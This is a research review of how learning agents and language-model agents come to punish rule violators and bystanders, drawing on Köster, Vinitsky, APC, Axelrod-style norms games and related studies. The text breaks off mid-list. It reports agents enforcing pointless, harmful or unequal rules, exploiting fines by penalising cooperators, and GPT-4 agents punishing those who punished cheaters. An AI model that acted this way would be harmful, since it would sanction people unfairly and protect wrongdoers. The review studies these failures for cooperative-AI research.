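Agents in the groups with taboos then learned to hit marked agents, and the number of successful punishments rose sharply. It later fell as agents learned to avoid the taboo berries, which left fewer violators to punish.

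Agents with two taboos broke more rules early in training and punished more often than agents with one. Once they started avoiding taboo berries, they improved faster. Late in training they ate fewer taboo berries in total, even though twice as many were available.

Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared the groups' total rewards. Groups with the silly rule earned significantly more than groups with only the important rule in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, although the difference in the sixth is not significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The silly rule therefore sped up learning, but there is no good evidence that it raised the groups' final rewards.

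To test what individual agents had learned, the researchers placed copies of them in an empty room with one berry or one marked agent. They measured how long each copy took to eat the berry or fire at the agent, with a limit of 30 steps and no further learning. Copies of agents trained with the silly rule avoided the pink berry more and punished the marked agent sooner.

Köster and colleagues favor the explanation that the second taboo gives agents more practice at punishing. Among the 15 populations with only the important rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). Among the 15 that also had the silly rule, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and not statistically significant. These correlations could also arise if some populations learned everything faster.

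The comparison between conditions is better evidence, because the researchers decided which populations had the second taboo. It shows that the taboo helped, but not exactly how. Agents with two taboos may have benefited from more practice at punishing, but they also had more experience of losing points shortly after eating a forbidden berry, which may have helped them learn what to avoid. Adding a few scripted violators to a group with one taboo could separate these explanations, since its members would get more practice at punishing without a second taboo to break.

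### Is enforcement a general skill?

Köster and colleagues argue that agents can transfer enforcement from one norm to another but have to learn compliance separately for each. An agent chases and hits a violator in the same way whatever the violator has done, so practice at enforcing one norm helps it enforce others. To comply, it has to recognise in advance which acts are violations, and an agent that has learned to avoid pink berries must still learn to avoid green ones. A pointless rule can help a group learn an important one by giving its members more violations to practise punishing.

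This is the most direct evidence that a general disposition to punish could be simpler than building in each norm separately, because agents learned a single skill that worked for both taboos. If the skill is as general as Köster and colleagues suggest, a designer could replace one taboo with another without retraining the agents to enforce it. They did not test this, because each population kept the same taboos throughout.

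The marks make enforcement easier to transfer between norms. The program gives every violator the same colour, so an enforcer never has to see the forbidden act or know which berry is taboo. Chasing and aiming should transfer in any environment, but without the marks, recognising violations would not, because agents would have to learn each norm to enforce it as well as to obey it.

Köster and colleagues compare their set-up to medieval Iceland, where an official, the law speaker, could publicly label acts unlawful, but ordinary people carried out the punishment. In their environment too, a central authority decides what counts as a violation and leaves only enforcement to the agents.

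A program that can detect every violation immediately could also deduct the 35 points itself, so no agent would have to give up reward to fire the beam or learn to aim it. The researchers wanted to explain why human societies have so many pointless rules, so they had no need to test this alternative. A designer would need to compare the two methods before concluding that punishment by other agents is simpler.

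### Who pays for punishment?

The environment rewards agents for punishing correctly. A punisher gains a net 15 points for hitting a marked agent, almost as much as it would get from four berries. Only one agent can collect this reward, because the mark disappears after the first hit. In the public goods game described earlier, B was better off if C punished A, but here B is better off punishing A before C can. Agents therefore have no incentive to leave punishment to others, so the experiment cannot show whether they would overcome second-order free riding.

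Without the payment, agents would have no selfish reason to punish. The poison harms only the agent that eats it, and berries are plentiful, so an agent gains nothing when others stop eating pink ones. The environment is therefore not a social dilemma. The agents learned to follow a rule that was good for them, which is easier to sustain than cooperation that requires each agent to give something up.

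Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied an "exogenously determined and hefty reward" for punishing, and that they have not shown that punishment would evolve. Dasgupta and Musolesi note that some human societies do let punishers take resources from the people they punish, and medieval Icelanders could seize an outlaw's property. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* nevertheless calls it unrealistic to assume that punishment directly benefits the punisher.

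Whether a reward for punishing is realistic matters less for artificial agents, because a designer can provide one. But someone must then decide which punishments to reward, and a designer who does so has already specified the norm.

Agents can be expected to punish when punishing is profitable enough. Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Punishment in Social Dilemma with Environmental Feedback*, modelled one population that plays a public goods game and another that oversees it. They proved that, from any starting mix of strategies, all the players end up cooperating and all the overseers end up choosing to punish, provided that overseers who choose to punish do better than the rest when players cooperate, and that the extra payoff from punishing exceeds its cost when players defect. In *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026), a deep learning method for public goods games, the program rather than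 another agent fines each defector, in proportion to the number of its neighbours that cooperate and at no cost to those neighbours.

### Agents that keep the fines they impose

Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien (2021), in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, tried to prevent second-order free riding by giving each fine to the agent that imposed it. Their agents used Q-learning with a table of scores instead of a neural network. At each step, an agent simultaneously chose whether to cooperate and which of its partner's possible actions, if any, to penalise. The agent collected the fine from its partner if the partner took that action, and lost nothing otherwise.

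The first tests used two-player games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player earned 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 1.5 points and the other lost 0.5. A 2-point fine worked best. If a cooperator correctly penalises a defector by this amount, the cooperator ends with 1.5 points and the defector with −0.5, the reverse of their payoffs without the fine. The agents consistently learned to cooperate within about 500 steps.

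In public goods games with 32, 64 or 128 agents, the program paired agents at random at each step so that they could fine each other. More than 90 percent learned to cooperate, whereas cooperation without fines was low and unstable. The fines were very large compared with the gain from defecting. In the game with 64 agents, defecting saved an agent 0.97 points, while the largest fine was 160.

With that fine, about 50 of the 64 agents ended up cooperating and penalising defection. Around ten cooperated but penalised others for cooperating, and about four defected and penalised cooperation. Because only about four defectors were left, an agent that penalised defection collected about 10 points per step on average. It would have collected about 150 by penalising cooperation instead.

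If enough agents discovered this, cooperating would become the less rewarding choice. The agents may not have discovered it because Schmid and colleagues gradually reduced the rate of random exploration almost to zero. Schmid and colleagues suggest this reduction may also explain why cooperation was stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Köster and colleagues' environment rewards agents only for punishing violators, while this one rewards them for penalising any act they correctly predict. Agents can therefore learn to punish without acquiring a lasting preference for punishing defection.

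### When punishing costs the punisher

In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) placed 10,000 Q-learning agents on a square grid, where each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. In each round, each cooperator had a 20 percent chance of punishing all of its defecting neighbours, and lost some of its own payoff for each one it punished.

The agents learned only whether to cooperate. Every cooperator punished with the same probability, so agents could not cooperate and leave punishment to others. As in Yamagishi and Takahashi's model, linking punishment to cooperation prevents this second-order free riding, but agents can still defect to avoid the payoff loss from punishing.

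Without punishment, about 47 percent of agents cooperated. When punishers lost few points, cooperation rose steadily as fines increased. Zhao and colleagues also show runs in which an agent lost 0.4 points for each neighbour it punished, compared with the 1 point that two cooperators each earned from a game. In these runs, cooperation collapsed almost completely with fines of 0.60 to 0.62 points but reached a high level with fines of 0.63 to 0.65. A fine that is too small can therefore be worse than none, because agents stop cooperating to avoid losing points by punishing others.

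When each punishment took 1 point from the punished agent and 0.525 from the punisher, the outcome depended on chance. Cooperation spread through the grid in one run and disappeared in another with identical settings. Agents learned to cooperate only where they saw at least two cooperators among themselves and their neighbours, so cooperation survived if small clusters of cooperators formed early enough.

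*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* presents APC, a method for agents with neural networks. APC also makes punishment costly, but the designer doesn't have to list the violations. Each agent trains a separate network to predict which of another agent's actions would reduce its own reward the most. The network assigns a probability to each possible action, and an action counts as a defection if its probability is higher than one divided by the number of possible actions.

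A formula then determines whether to punish:

probability of punishing = 1 − share of earlier periods in which punishment failed.

An agent starts by punishing every defection it detects. If punishment fails in two out of five periods, the probability that the agent punishes a detected defection drops to 60 percent. Punishment fails in a period if the target keeps defecting about as often as before, unless the target hardly defects at all. In a public goods game with partial contributions, agents gave the full punishment for contributing nothing, 79 percent of it for contributing 0.1, and 70 percent for contributing 0.2, because the network rated smaller contributions as more harmful.

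The main tests used four games, in which a punisher paid as much as its target lost:

- In the Coin Game, two agents earn 1 point for any coin they collect, but taking a coin of the other's colour costs the other agent 2 points.
- In the snowdrift game, an agent pays 4 points to clear a pile of snow, and all four agents gain 6.
- In the stag hunt, an agent can catch a hare alone for 1 point or join at least one other to catch a stag worth 10 shared points.
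- In the foraging game, which comes from Köster and colleagues, some agents can eat forbidden berries worth 4 points. This permanently reduces the value of everyone else's berries from 3 points to 1, so the violation now harms others.

APC produced the highest or near-highest group rewards in all four. The table compares it with two altered versions, one with an untrained prediction network and one that punishes every detected defection. The scores exclude the points that agents lose by punishing or being punished.

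| Game | APC | Untrained prediction network | Every detected defection punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.6 | 0.0 | 24.6 |
| Snowdrift | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag hunt | 19.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

The prediction network was essential, but adjusting the probability of punishment made almost no difference when all the agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting and there was little to punish. The adjustment saved agents from wasting points on punishment only when they faced scripted opponents that never stopped defecting. Among agents that can learn, punishing every violation seems to work just as well as adjusting the probability. That supports the simplicity claim, provided that agents can recognise violations and reliably punish them.

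The methods that APC outperformed show how hard this is to learn. Four of them gave agents punishment as an extra action. One was standard deep reinforcement learning, and the other three added ways to anticipate other agents' learning, influence their actions or share rewards with them. The method that shared rewards did well in the Coin Game, but none of the four stopped agents from eating the forbidden berries in the foraging game, and neither did a fifth method, in which a separate network learned when to punish to maximise the group's total reward.

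Rewarding agents for punishing caused a different problem. Agents using Schmid and colleagues' method neglected the game to collect fines, and did worse than standard deep reinforcement learning agents in the snowdrift, stag hunt and foraging games. Another method rewarded agents for punishing in line with the group, but in the Coin Game its agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

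APC avoids both problems because its agents punish according to the formula instead of learning whether to punish. They learn which actions harm them and how to act in the game, but they cannot save points by leaving punishment to others.

This is clear from the mathematical argument that APC agents will cooperate in a public goods game. Each agent's expected cost of punishing is the same whether it contributes or not, so the cost cancels out of the comparison. An agent does better by contributing if

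er/n − e + (n − 1)δ > 0,

where n is the number of agents, e is the contribution, r is the factor by which the game multiplies contributions, and δ is the fine from each of the other agents. With five agents, a contribution of 1 and a factor of 3, the fine only needs to exceed 0.1. In the simulations, agents needed a fine of 0.3 to cooperate fully at every punishment cost tested. With a fine of 0.2, cooperation failed when punishing cost 0.5 or more, so the cost does interfere with learning even though it cancels out in the argument.

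APC's agents also treat anything that harms them as a violation. That happens to match what the group would want to prevent in these games, but in a competitive market, an agent might punish a rival for offering a better price.

### Punishing bystanders is still untested

None of these systems contains metapunishment. The designers instead encouraged punishment by making it profitable or by taking the decision away from the agents.

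| Study | Effect of punishing on the punisher | What determines whether an agent punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Köster and colleagues | Gains 15 points if the target is marked, loses 20 if not | Learning |
| Schmid and colleagues | Gains the fine | Learning |
| Zhao and colleagues | Pays a cost | A fixed 20 percent chance for cooperators |
| *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* | Pays a cost | A formula |

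Köster and colleagues conjecture that if their program also marked agents that saw a violation and failed to punish it, other agents would learn to punish them too. They probably would, since each punishment would earn them 15 points. But that would only show that agents can learn to pursue another reward. To test a metanorm, the researchers would have to remove the reward and see whether the threat of metapunishment was enough to keep agents punishing.

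They would also need to define a failure to punish. In Axelrod's game, every witness can punish the same defector, but in the berry world the first hit removes the mark. If seven agents see a violation and one punishes it, the program would need a rule for telling whether the other six ignored the violator or were too slow.

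## How do agents know what to punish, and can they end up enforcing bad rules?

In most experiments so far, the designer decided which acts counted as violations. Köster and colleagues' program, for instance, marked every agent that ate a taboo berry, even if the berry was harmless. The strongest reading of "punish violations as they occur" requires agents to learn for themselves what their group disapproves of, because nobody programs the norm in. Vinitsky and colleagues built deep reinforcement learning agents that learn this by using one another's punishments as training data.

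### Learning from what others punish

The agents share a small two-dimensional world and can punish one another with a short-range "zapping" beam. Whenever one agent has another in range, it can fire, which counts as disapproval, or hold fire, which counts as approval. Every agent receives a record of all these choices, including those it did not witness. The record shows who could have zapped whom, whether they did, and what the potential punisher saw just beforehand. Vinitsky and colleagues compare it to a database that logs every time one driver honks at another.

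Each agent uses the record in three steps:

1. It trains a classifier, a separate neural network that looks at what a potential punisher saw and estimates the probability of a zap.
2. When another agent comes into range, it applies the classifier to its own view and passes the prediction to the network that chooses its actions.
3. If it zaps and the classifier put the probability at 50 percent or more, it receives a small internal reward. If it zaps when the probability was lower, it receives a penalty twice as large. It gains and loses nothing by holding fire.

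Agents also have a reason to avoid the beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts takes 10 points from the target and removes it from the world for another 25 steps. So agents learn to enforce the group's norm because doing so earns an internal reward, and to comply with it because violators are hit.

A norm can start from a very weak pattern partly because the classifier's training gives zaps and non-zaps equal total weight, however rare zaps are. An ideal classifier would therefore predict a zap in any situation where agents zap more often than average. Suppose agents zap at 3 percent of all opportunities but at 5 percent of those where the target is blue. The classifier would treat being blue as disapproved of, even though agents pass up 95 percent of their opportunities to zap blue targets. The internal reward would then lead agents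 to zap blue targets more often, which would strengthen the pattern in the next batch of training data. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a "bandwagon" effect, in which weak patterns in the agents' early, mostly random behaviour grow into norms.

### What the groups settled on

In the first environment, 16 agents share a field of red, green and blue berries and can replant any patch in a colour of their choice. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone benefits if the group settles on one. Half the agents earn 2 points from a red berry and 1 from any other, the other half have the same preference for green, and none prefers blue. Planting also takes time that each agent would rather spend eating. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so others can usually recognise a free rider.

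In the second environment, agents earn a point for each apple they eat, and apples grow best if the group clears one of two kinds of pollution and leaves the other. Clearing both equally is no better than clearing neither.

Vinitsky and colleagues compared their agents with agents that used the same learning algorithm but had no internal reward for punishing. Over 20 runs in the berry field, the dominant colour came to cover more than half the field on average, and their agents earned more overall than the comparison agents, even with losses from zaps subtracted. In ten runs of the second environment, the groups focused on one kind of pollution and again earned more.

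With the internal reward, agents zapped about as often in the berry field and more often in the pollution environment, so their higher earnings did not come from zapping less. The reward changed whom they zapped, making them more likely to target free riders and agents planting a minority colour than agents planting the dominant one. Agents without the reward also used the beam, for example to drive rivals away from food.

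Some groups settled on planting blue berries. If agents happened to plant blue early and zapped free riders, the classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and the group stayed with it. A blue berry is worth 1 point to everyone, while a red or green one is worth 1.5 on average, so a blue field with the same number of berries is worth a third less. It can still be better than a mixed field where few berries grow, but no agent would have chosen it over both a red field and a green one.

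These results are good evidence that a group of learning agents can settle on a norm its designers did not choose, though the designers gave the agents a short list of possible norms.

### What the designers still had to supply

The designers defined sanctions, rewarded agents for punishing in line with the group, and made violations visible. The classifier takes a single image as input, so it can learn a norm only if breaking it leaves a visible trace. In these environments, that trace is mainly an agent's colour.

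Once most of the berry field was one colour, agents had little left to plant, so they turned grey as they ate and others mistook them for free riders. Agents learned to recolour berries rapidly to avoid looking grey, which meant the group had started enforcing a wasteful rule. Vinitsky and colleagues had to remove it by changing the environment so that agents turned grey less often as the field became more uniform.

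The researchers also had to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps in the pollution environment and 100 million in the berry field. When they let training continue in the pollution environment, earnings rose sharply and then fell. They suggest two possible reasons. One is that once agents stop free riding, there are no new examples of agents zapping free riders, and a neural network can forget examples it is no longer trained on. The other is that agents that still zap at random now mostly hit cooperators, so the classifiers learn to disapprove of cooperation.

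Axelrod's metanorm has a similar weakness, since agents can lose their willingness to punish during long periods without violations. Here they may instead forget what to punish. Freezing the classifiers prevents that, but it also stops the group from learning to disapprove of anything new.

The public record helped too. When each agent learned only from sanctions it had seen itself, groups earned more than those without the internal reward but less than those with the full record. A network of agents owned by rival companies might lack such a record, or some agents might falsify it.

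### Inferring rules without any punishment

Agents can also infer norms from what others do and don't do. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, gave agents a list of 68 candidate rules for a world with apple trees and a river that becomes polluted. One rule bans taking apples from someone else's territory. Another requires agents in the cleaner role to clean the river once it is more than 30 percent polluted.

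Each agent assumes that the others share some of these rules and otherwise pursue their own interests. It can plan ahead, so it can work out how others would probably act with and without each rule. It then updates its beliefs about each rule separately by Bayes' rule:

new odds that the rule exists = old odds × (probability of the action if the rule exists ÷ probability of the action if not).

Suppose an agent starts out 5 percent sure that there is a ban on taking apples from others' territory. It sees another agent walk past such apples, which is twice as likely if the ban exists. This doubles the odds that the ban exists, from 1:19 to 2:19. After nine such observations, the agent is about 96 percent sure.

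In the main test, a newcomer joined three experienced agents that followed five of the rules. It complied with any rule it was at least 95 percent sure of, because its designers had given it a strong internal motive to obey. The newcomer learned most of the rules within 300 steps without any agent punishing another, whereas agents that learn norms from sanctions by deep reinforcement learning need millions of steps. The comparison favors the newcomer, which starts with a list of candidate rules and a reasonably accurate model of its world, while Vinitsky and colleagues' agents start with raw images and untrained networks.

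The newcomer also learned many rules that nobody was following. By the end, it had identified 83 percent of the real rules on average, but only 32 percent of the rules it believed in were real, which is about four real rules and nine false ones. Some of the false rules were variants of real ones, such as a duty to clean the river at 40 percent pollution instead of 30. Others came from coincidences. For example, because the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, the newcomer never saw anyone move when pollution was above 55 percent, and concluded that moving then was forbidden.

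An agent that obeys a spurious rule mostly harms itself, by passing up things it could have done, but if it also enforces the rule, it punishes others for doing nothing wrong. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did not let their agents punish, but they suggest that sanctions could provide evidence that a rule exists as well as a motive to obey it. Sanctions might also correct some of these errors, because if nobody punishes an agent for moving near a polluted river, moving there is probably allowed.

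Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also started three agents with no established rules. The agents tried out rules they thought might exist, took one another's compliance as evidence, and converged on a shared set. Many of these rules had no useful function, but they persisted because agents had an internal motive to obey any rule they believed in.

When newcomers replaced agents that died, a ban on eating too many apples survived even with lifespans of only 50 steps, but duties attached to a particular role often disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps. A young cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from, and agents sometimes abandoned a duty halfway through.

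Sengupta and colleagues' version of Axelrod's game also separates the willingness to punish from the content of the norm, by storing the written-out rules as data. Events during a simulation can then change the rules without anyone rewriting the code. But agents don't infer new rules from what others do or punish, so the designer still has to specify them. The designer also has to specify how serious each violation is, because an agent that can't avoid breaking a rule picks the least serious violation.

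Their flood scenario had no rule for punishing agents that left violations unpunished, so enforcement relied on the vengefulness agents had already acquired in Axelrod's game.

### Telling offenders which rule they broke

A zap shows that somebody disapproves, but the target has to work out why. People often explain why they are punishing someone, and Andrighetto and Villatoro, in *The Normative Power of Sanction*, simulated the difference this makes. They use "punishment" for a penalty that only takes points from the offender, and "sanction" for one that also tells the offender, and possibly any onlookers, that the act broke a norm.

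Their 100 agents repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with random partners. Two cooperators earned 3 points each and two defectors 1 each, while a lone defector earned 5 and left its partner with nothing. The agents, based on a design called EMIL-I-A, weighed their payoffs against how important the norm of cooperation currently seemed to them. An agent recognised the norm only after receiving at least two messages that stated it and seeing ten acts that followed or defended it. From then on, the norm's importance to the agent changed with experience:

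| What the agent experiences | Weight in the norm's importance |
|---|---|
| It obeys or breaks the norm itself | +0.99 or −0.99 |
| A sanction, or a message stating the norm | +0.99 |
| A bare punishment | +0.33 |
| Another agent obeys the norm | +0.33 |
| A defection goes unpunished | −0.66 |

With a penalty of 3 points, a lone defector ended with 2 points instead of the 3 it would have earned by cooperating. This established cooperation only if agents used sanctions and at least 70 of the 100 held the norm from the start. With a penalty of 5 points, punishment worked too, but agents using sanctions needed about 17 percent fewer penalties, and the total cost was lower by the same proportion. When Andrighetto and Villatoro made all penalties impossible after step 600, agents that had used sanctions kept cooperating for longer.

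These results largely follow from the weights. A sanction counts three times as much as a bare punishment, so it is bound to make the norm seem more important. Andrighetto and Villatoro took the weights from psychological research on littering. The simulation shows what would follow if those weights applied to cooperation, but it is not separate evidence that they do.

Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues (2012), in *Distributed Punishment as a Norm-Signalling Tool*, looked for a similar effect in people. Each participant played a public goods game in a group of four without knowing that the other three players were programs. After ten rounds, none, one, two or three of the programs began to punish free riding. A punished participant lost the whole payoff for that round, no matter how many programs punished. People cooperated most when all three programs punished free riding.

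Since the loss was the same in each case, Villatoro and colleagues suggest that several punishers look more like defenders of a shared norm than a single punisher does. They don't report the number of participants or any significance tests, so this is weak evidence. They also ran the three-punisher version with Q-learning agents that responded only to payoffs. Those agents cooperated almost as much as people did, which suggests that the penalty itself produced most of the cooperation.

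Explanations have a clearer advantage in an enforcement system. If a punisher names the rule, newcomers don't have to guess it from colours or coincidences, and others can object if the rule is bad.

### Why punishment can sustain almost any rule

Nothing described so far makes agents check whether a rule is worth enforcing. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson raised this objection in the title of a 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. They studied what they called moralistic strategies, in which agents follow a rule, punish anyone who breaks it, and punish anyone who fails to punish. Prietula and Conway cite their finding that such strategies can be evolutionarily stable, meaning that once almost everyone follows one, a rare agent that behaves differently does worse. This stability depends on punishing non-punishers because, as Henrich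 and Boyd (2001) explain, second-order free riding otherwise keeps punishment from rising above a modest frequency.

Punishment keeps a rule stable if it makes agents lose more by breaking the rule than by obeying it, and more by sparing a violator than by punishing one. Suppose a group of five has a rule that everyone must perform a pointless ritual. Each agent loses 10 points by performing it, and a punisher gives up 1 point to remove 3 from its target. An agent that skips the ritual saves 10 points but loses 12 to the other four. An agent that performs the ritual but spares someone who skipped it saves 1 point and loses 9 to the remaining three. These sums leave out the ritual's effect on the group, so they would be the same if it saved lives or did serious harm.

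In Axelrod's game, the content of the rule does make a small difference, because agents reproduce according to their relative scores. The next table uses Axelrod's punishments and assumes that every agent is fully vengeful. In each case, an agent gains 3 points by breaking the rule, the same as for defecting in the original game.

| Effect of a violation on each of the other 19 agents | Visibility below which breaking the rule puts an agent ahead | Expected loss from sparing a violator that one has seen |
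|---|---|---|
| Each loses 1 point (Axelrod's norm against defection) | 2.4% | 2.6 points |
| No effect (a pointless rule) | 1.8% | 1.9 points |
| Each gains 1 point (a harmful rule) | 1.2% | 1.3 points |

Agents would obey the harmful rule most strictly, because an agent that broke it would help its competitors and so reduce its own lead over them. But strict obedience also weakens enforcement, because the expected loss from sparing a violator falls below the 2 points an agent loses by punishing one. Under Axelrod's rules, a harmful norm would therefore probably not last as long as a useful one. This results from the scoring, though, so a designer could not count on it elsewhere. For example, Vinitsky and colleagues' agents receive the same internal reward whatever the group has come to disapprove of.

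Other work suggests that harmful norms are a general problem. In the evolutionary model of *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms*, harmful norms are just as likely to evolve as beneficial ones, because a norm's evolution depends on how much it burdens the individual, not on what it does for the group. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* mentions norms of sexual purity as a real example of punishment enforcing norms that do no social good.

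### When one group is stronger

A rule against defection can also become unfair because some agents can enforce it better than others. Axelrod tested this with a strong group of 20 agents and a weak group of 10, and Prietula and Conway repeated the test. An agent that defected harmed only members of the other group, and only they could punish it. A strong agent's punishment took 9 points from a defector, while a weak agent's took 3. If an agent saw a defector from the other group and didn't punish it, members of the agent's own group could metapunish the agent. Each group evolved separately.

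The payoffs heavily favour the strong group. Even if everyone always punished, a strong agent that defected would gain 3 points and could expect to lose only 30S, where S is the visibility, so defecting would benefit it whenever S was below 10 percent. A weak agent would face twice as many punishers, each taking three times as many points. It could expect to lose 180S points, so defecting would benefit it only if S was below about 1.7 percent.

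Axelrod found that without metanorms, both the strong and the weak group became bold and stopped punishing. Even strong agents left enforcement to others. With metanorms, the strong group found it relatively easy to keep the weak group from defecting, but the weak group had much more trouble restraining the strong one.

In Prietula and Conway's runs with Axelrod's single vengefulness trait, metanorms reduced boldness, but it stayed above the midpoint of the 0 to 7 scale in both groups. When agents could punish bystanders less readily than violators, the weak group's boldness fell to 1.61, while the strong group's did not change. Strong agents became more vengeful towards weak defectors and seldom punished their own bystanders. The strong group kept defecting while imposing on the weak group what Prietula and Conway call a norm against others defecting.

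Separating the two kinds of punishment did no harm in the runs with a single group, but here it helped the strong group dominate the weak one. A designer who tests a metanorm only among equally powerful agents could therefore miss this harm. The risk seems real for AI agents, since some will have more computing power, copies or control over shared resources than others.

### When agents disagree about the rule

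In the examples so far, every agent that punished enforced the same norm as the rest of its group, or at least learned from the same record. But companies may train their agents separately and give them different ideas of what counts as fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when such agents meet.

Suppose two agents each choose one of two plans and get nothing unless they choose the same one. The first plan gives them 6 and 2 points, and the second gives them 3 each. An agent that wants the highest total will insist on the first plan, and one that wants to protect the worse-off party will insist on the second. Both principles are reasonable, but if neither agent gives way, both get nothing.

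Stastny and colleagues tested learning agents that cooperate until they detect a defection and then punish it. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained separately usually cooperated when they met. In games like the example above, separately trained agents that shared a principle of fairness cooperated slightly less well than agents trained together, and those that did not share one cooperated much less well.

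In one of the games, two coins appear at a time. The agents earn the highest total if they always collect one of the coins together, but one agent benefits more from this than the other. An agent that values equality will therefore treat it as fair for the disadvantaged agent to occasionally take the second coin for itself. Some agents punished behaviour that followed a different principle of fairness because they classified it as defection.

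Metapunishment could make such a dispute harder to end. Each side would have reason to punish its own members for tolerating the other side's behaviour, as agents do in Axelrod's two-group game.

Stastny and colleagues reduced the problem by giving each agent a set of acceptable principles instead of one. Before punishing, the agent checks whether the other agent is following a different principle. If so, it picks again at random from its own set. Two such agents failed to coordinate only when their sets shared no principles.

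However, others can exploit this flexibility. If an agent accepts either principle and its partner accepts only its own favourite, the two will always end up following the partner's favourite. Each company therefore has some reason to build a stubborn agent, although two stubborn agents may never cooperate. The method also requires the designer to list the principles in advance and write the procedure for switching between them.

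### Is following the group the point?

A defender of learned norms can reply that agents should adopt whatever their group enforces, because no fixed list of rules will fit every group or stay up to date. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, makes a version of this argument about AI in *Alignment is social* (2025). She argues that people can work out an unfamiliar community's rules by observation, and that AI systems need the same general ability, which she calls normative competence.

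On this view, a newcomer should watch especially for what people punish, because punishment sustains norms. Metanorms give it another reason to learn the rules, since others will probably punish it for letting violations pass. Observation matters most for arbitrary rules. A newcomer could guess that a group expects its members to share food, but could not work out a harmless taboo by thinking about what would benefit everyone.

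Hadfield argues that AI systems should not simply copy the reactions of whoever is nearby, and will need digital institutions from which they can learn how a society currently classifies behaviour. Human groups have institutions, from discussions around a fire to supreme courts, that settle what a vague or disputed rule means. In simulations, Hadfield's group is testing authoritative sources that all the agents know the others will consult when deciding what to punish. Such a source could help agents avoid spurious rules and resolve disagreements, but the content of the norm would then no longer come from punishment alone.

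This is a strong argument against writing every norm into an agent in advance, but a less convincing answer to the problem of bad rules. Hadfield expects competition between groups to favour those whose institutions keep norms stable and adaptable. Prietula and Conway similarly note that punishment within one group can stabilise almost any behaviour, and that only competition between groups favours norms that make a group work well. But a harmful norm can last a long time before a better-run group displaces it, and there may be no such group. Competition also favours groups that survive, and a group can survive while treating some of its members badly.

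Existing systems also don't adapt as freely as the argument requires. Vinitsky and colleagues had to freeze their agents' sense of right and wrong to keep it from decaying, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents adapt quickly but only by choosing from a list of norms. Even an agent that could follow any change in its group's norms would also learn the unjust ones. A designer could forbid it to enforce certain kinds of rule, whatever the group does, but that would mean writing some norms in after all, at least where enforcing the wrong rule would do the most harm.

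## Do language-model agents punish violators and those who let violations pass?

A language model can learn what people disapprove of from its training text, which contains many examples of people breaking rules and others objecting, so it does not need to be punished millions of times. A designer can also state a new norm in a sentence, and the agent can explain in words why it punished someone or held back. In most experiments the network stays fixed, so an agent's behaviour changes only when its prompt does, either because the prompt now includes a record of earlier rounds or because the experimenters replace it with a more successful agent's prompt.

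Results from language-model agents are harder to interpret because agents that punish free riders may be responding to the game or reproducing a well-known experiment from their training data. Bin Tareaf (2026) set out to measure this problem in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*.

Language models also seem to have learned too harsh a view of enforcement. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Right and Wrong*) asked 871 people and six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, how observers would react to everyday violations. People expected relatives and close friends to do nothing 22 percent of the time, and strangers 60 percent. The models predicted punishment in many cases where people expected inaction, and they matched people's judgments less well the more distant the observer was. Rai and colleagues call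 these expectations metanorms, but in Axelrod's terms they mostly concern first-order punishment, which targets the violator. They are also predictions about other people, and an agent may behave differently when punishing lowers its own payoff.

### Axelrod's game as a conversation

*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) adapted the norms game for seven GPT-4 agents. Each agent took a test, earning about 50 points if it was honest and about 30 more if it cheated. The announced scores revealed who had cheated, and the agents then discussed the scores one speaker at a time. A speaker could choose who spoke next or punish somebody, giving up 20 points to deduct 90 from the target. These amounts are ten times Axelrod's, but the listed payoffs include no loss to the other agents when one cheats.

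Each agent's prompt gave its boldness and vengefulness as scores out of 7. Agents punished most in groups where both traits were high, and rarely punished in groups where either was low.

In the episodes that Horiguchi and colleagues report, agents punished others for punishing cheats. In rounds where nearly everyone had cheated, they did so on the grounds that the punishers were disrupting order. In other rounds, when an honest agent punished a cheat, a second cheat retaliated. The researchers conclude that metanorms emerged from the discussions, and describe them as norms for punishing agents that fail to punish cheating. The agents did enforce a norm about punishment, but it protected violators. Some of the Brown University students likewise penalised people for punishing free riders.

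In a separate test, agents with high scores passed on their traits for 40 generations. Average boldness and vengefulness circled around the middle of the range. Horiguchi and colleagues take this as a sign that balanced traits help agents survive, but mutation alone could produce a similar pattern. The seven agents had only fourteen traits in total, and the program replaced one with a random value in every generation.

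### Punishing bystanders over a restaurant bill

In April 2025, Warnakulasuriya et al. published a test in which some agents did have instructions to punish bystanders. Eight agents, all running Llama-3-70B-Instruct, met in two groups of four at a café and a pub. Each group split its bill equally, so an agent that ordered the premium meal passed part of the price on to the others. Ordering the budget meal counted as cooperating.

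The researchers took four strategies from Boyd and Richerson's model and wrote them into the agents' prompts:

- A cooperator-punisher cooperates and punishes defectors.
- An easy-going cooperator cooperates and never punishes.
- A reluctant cooperator defects until somebody punishes it, then cooperates from then on without punishing others.
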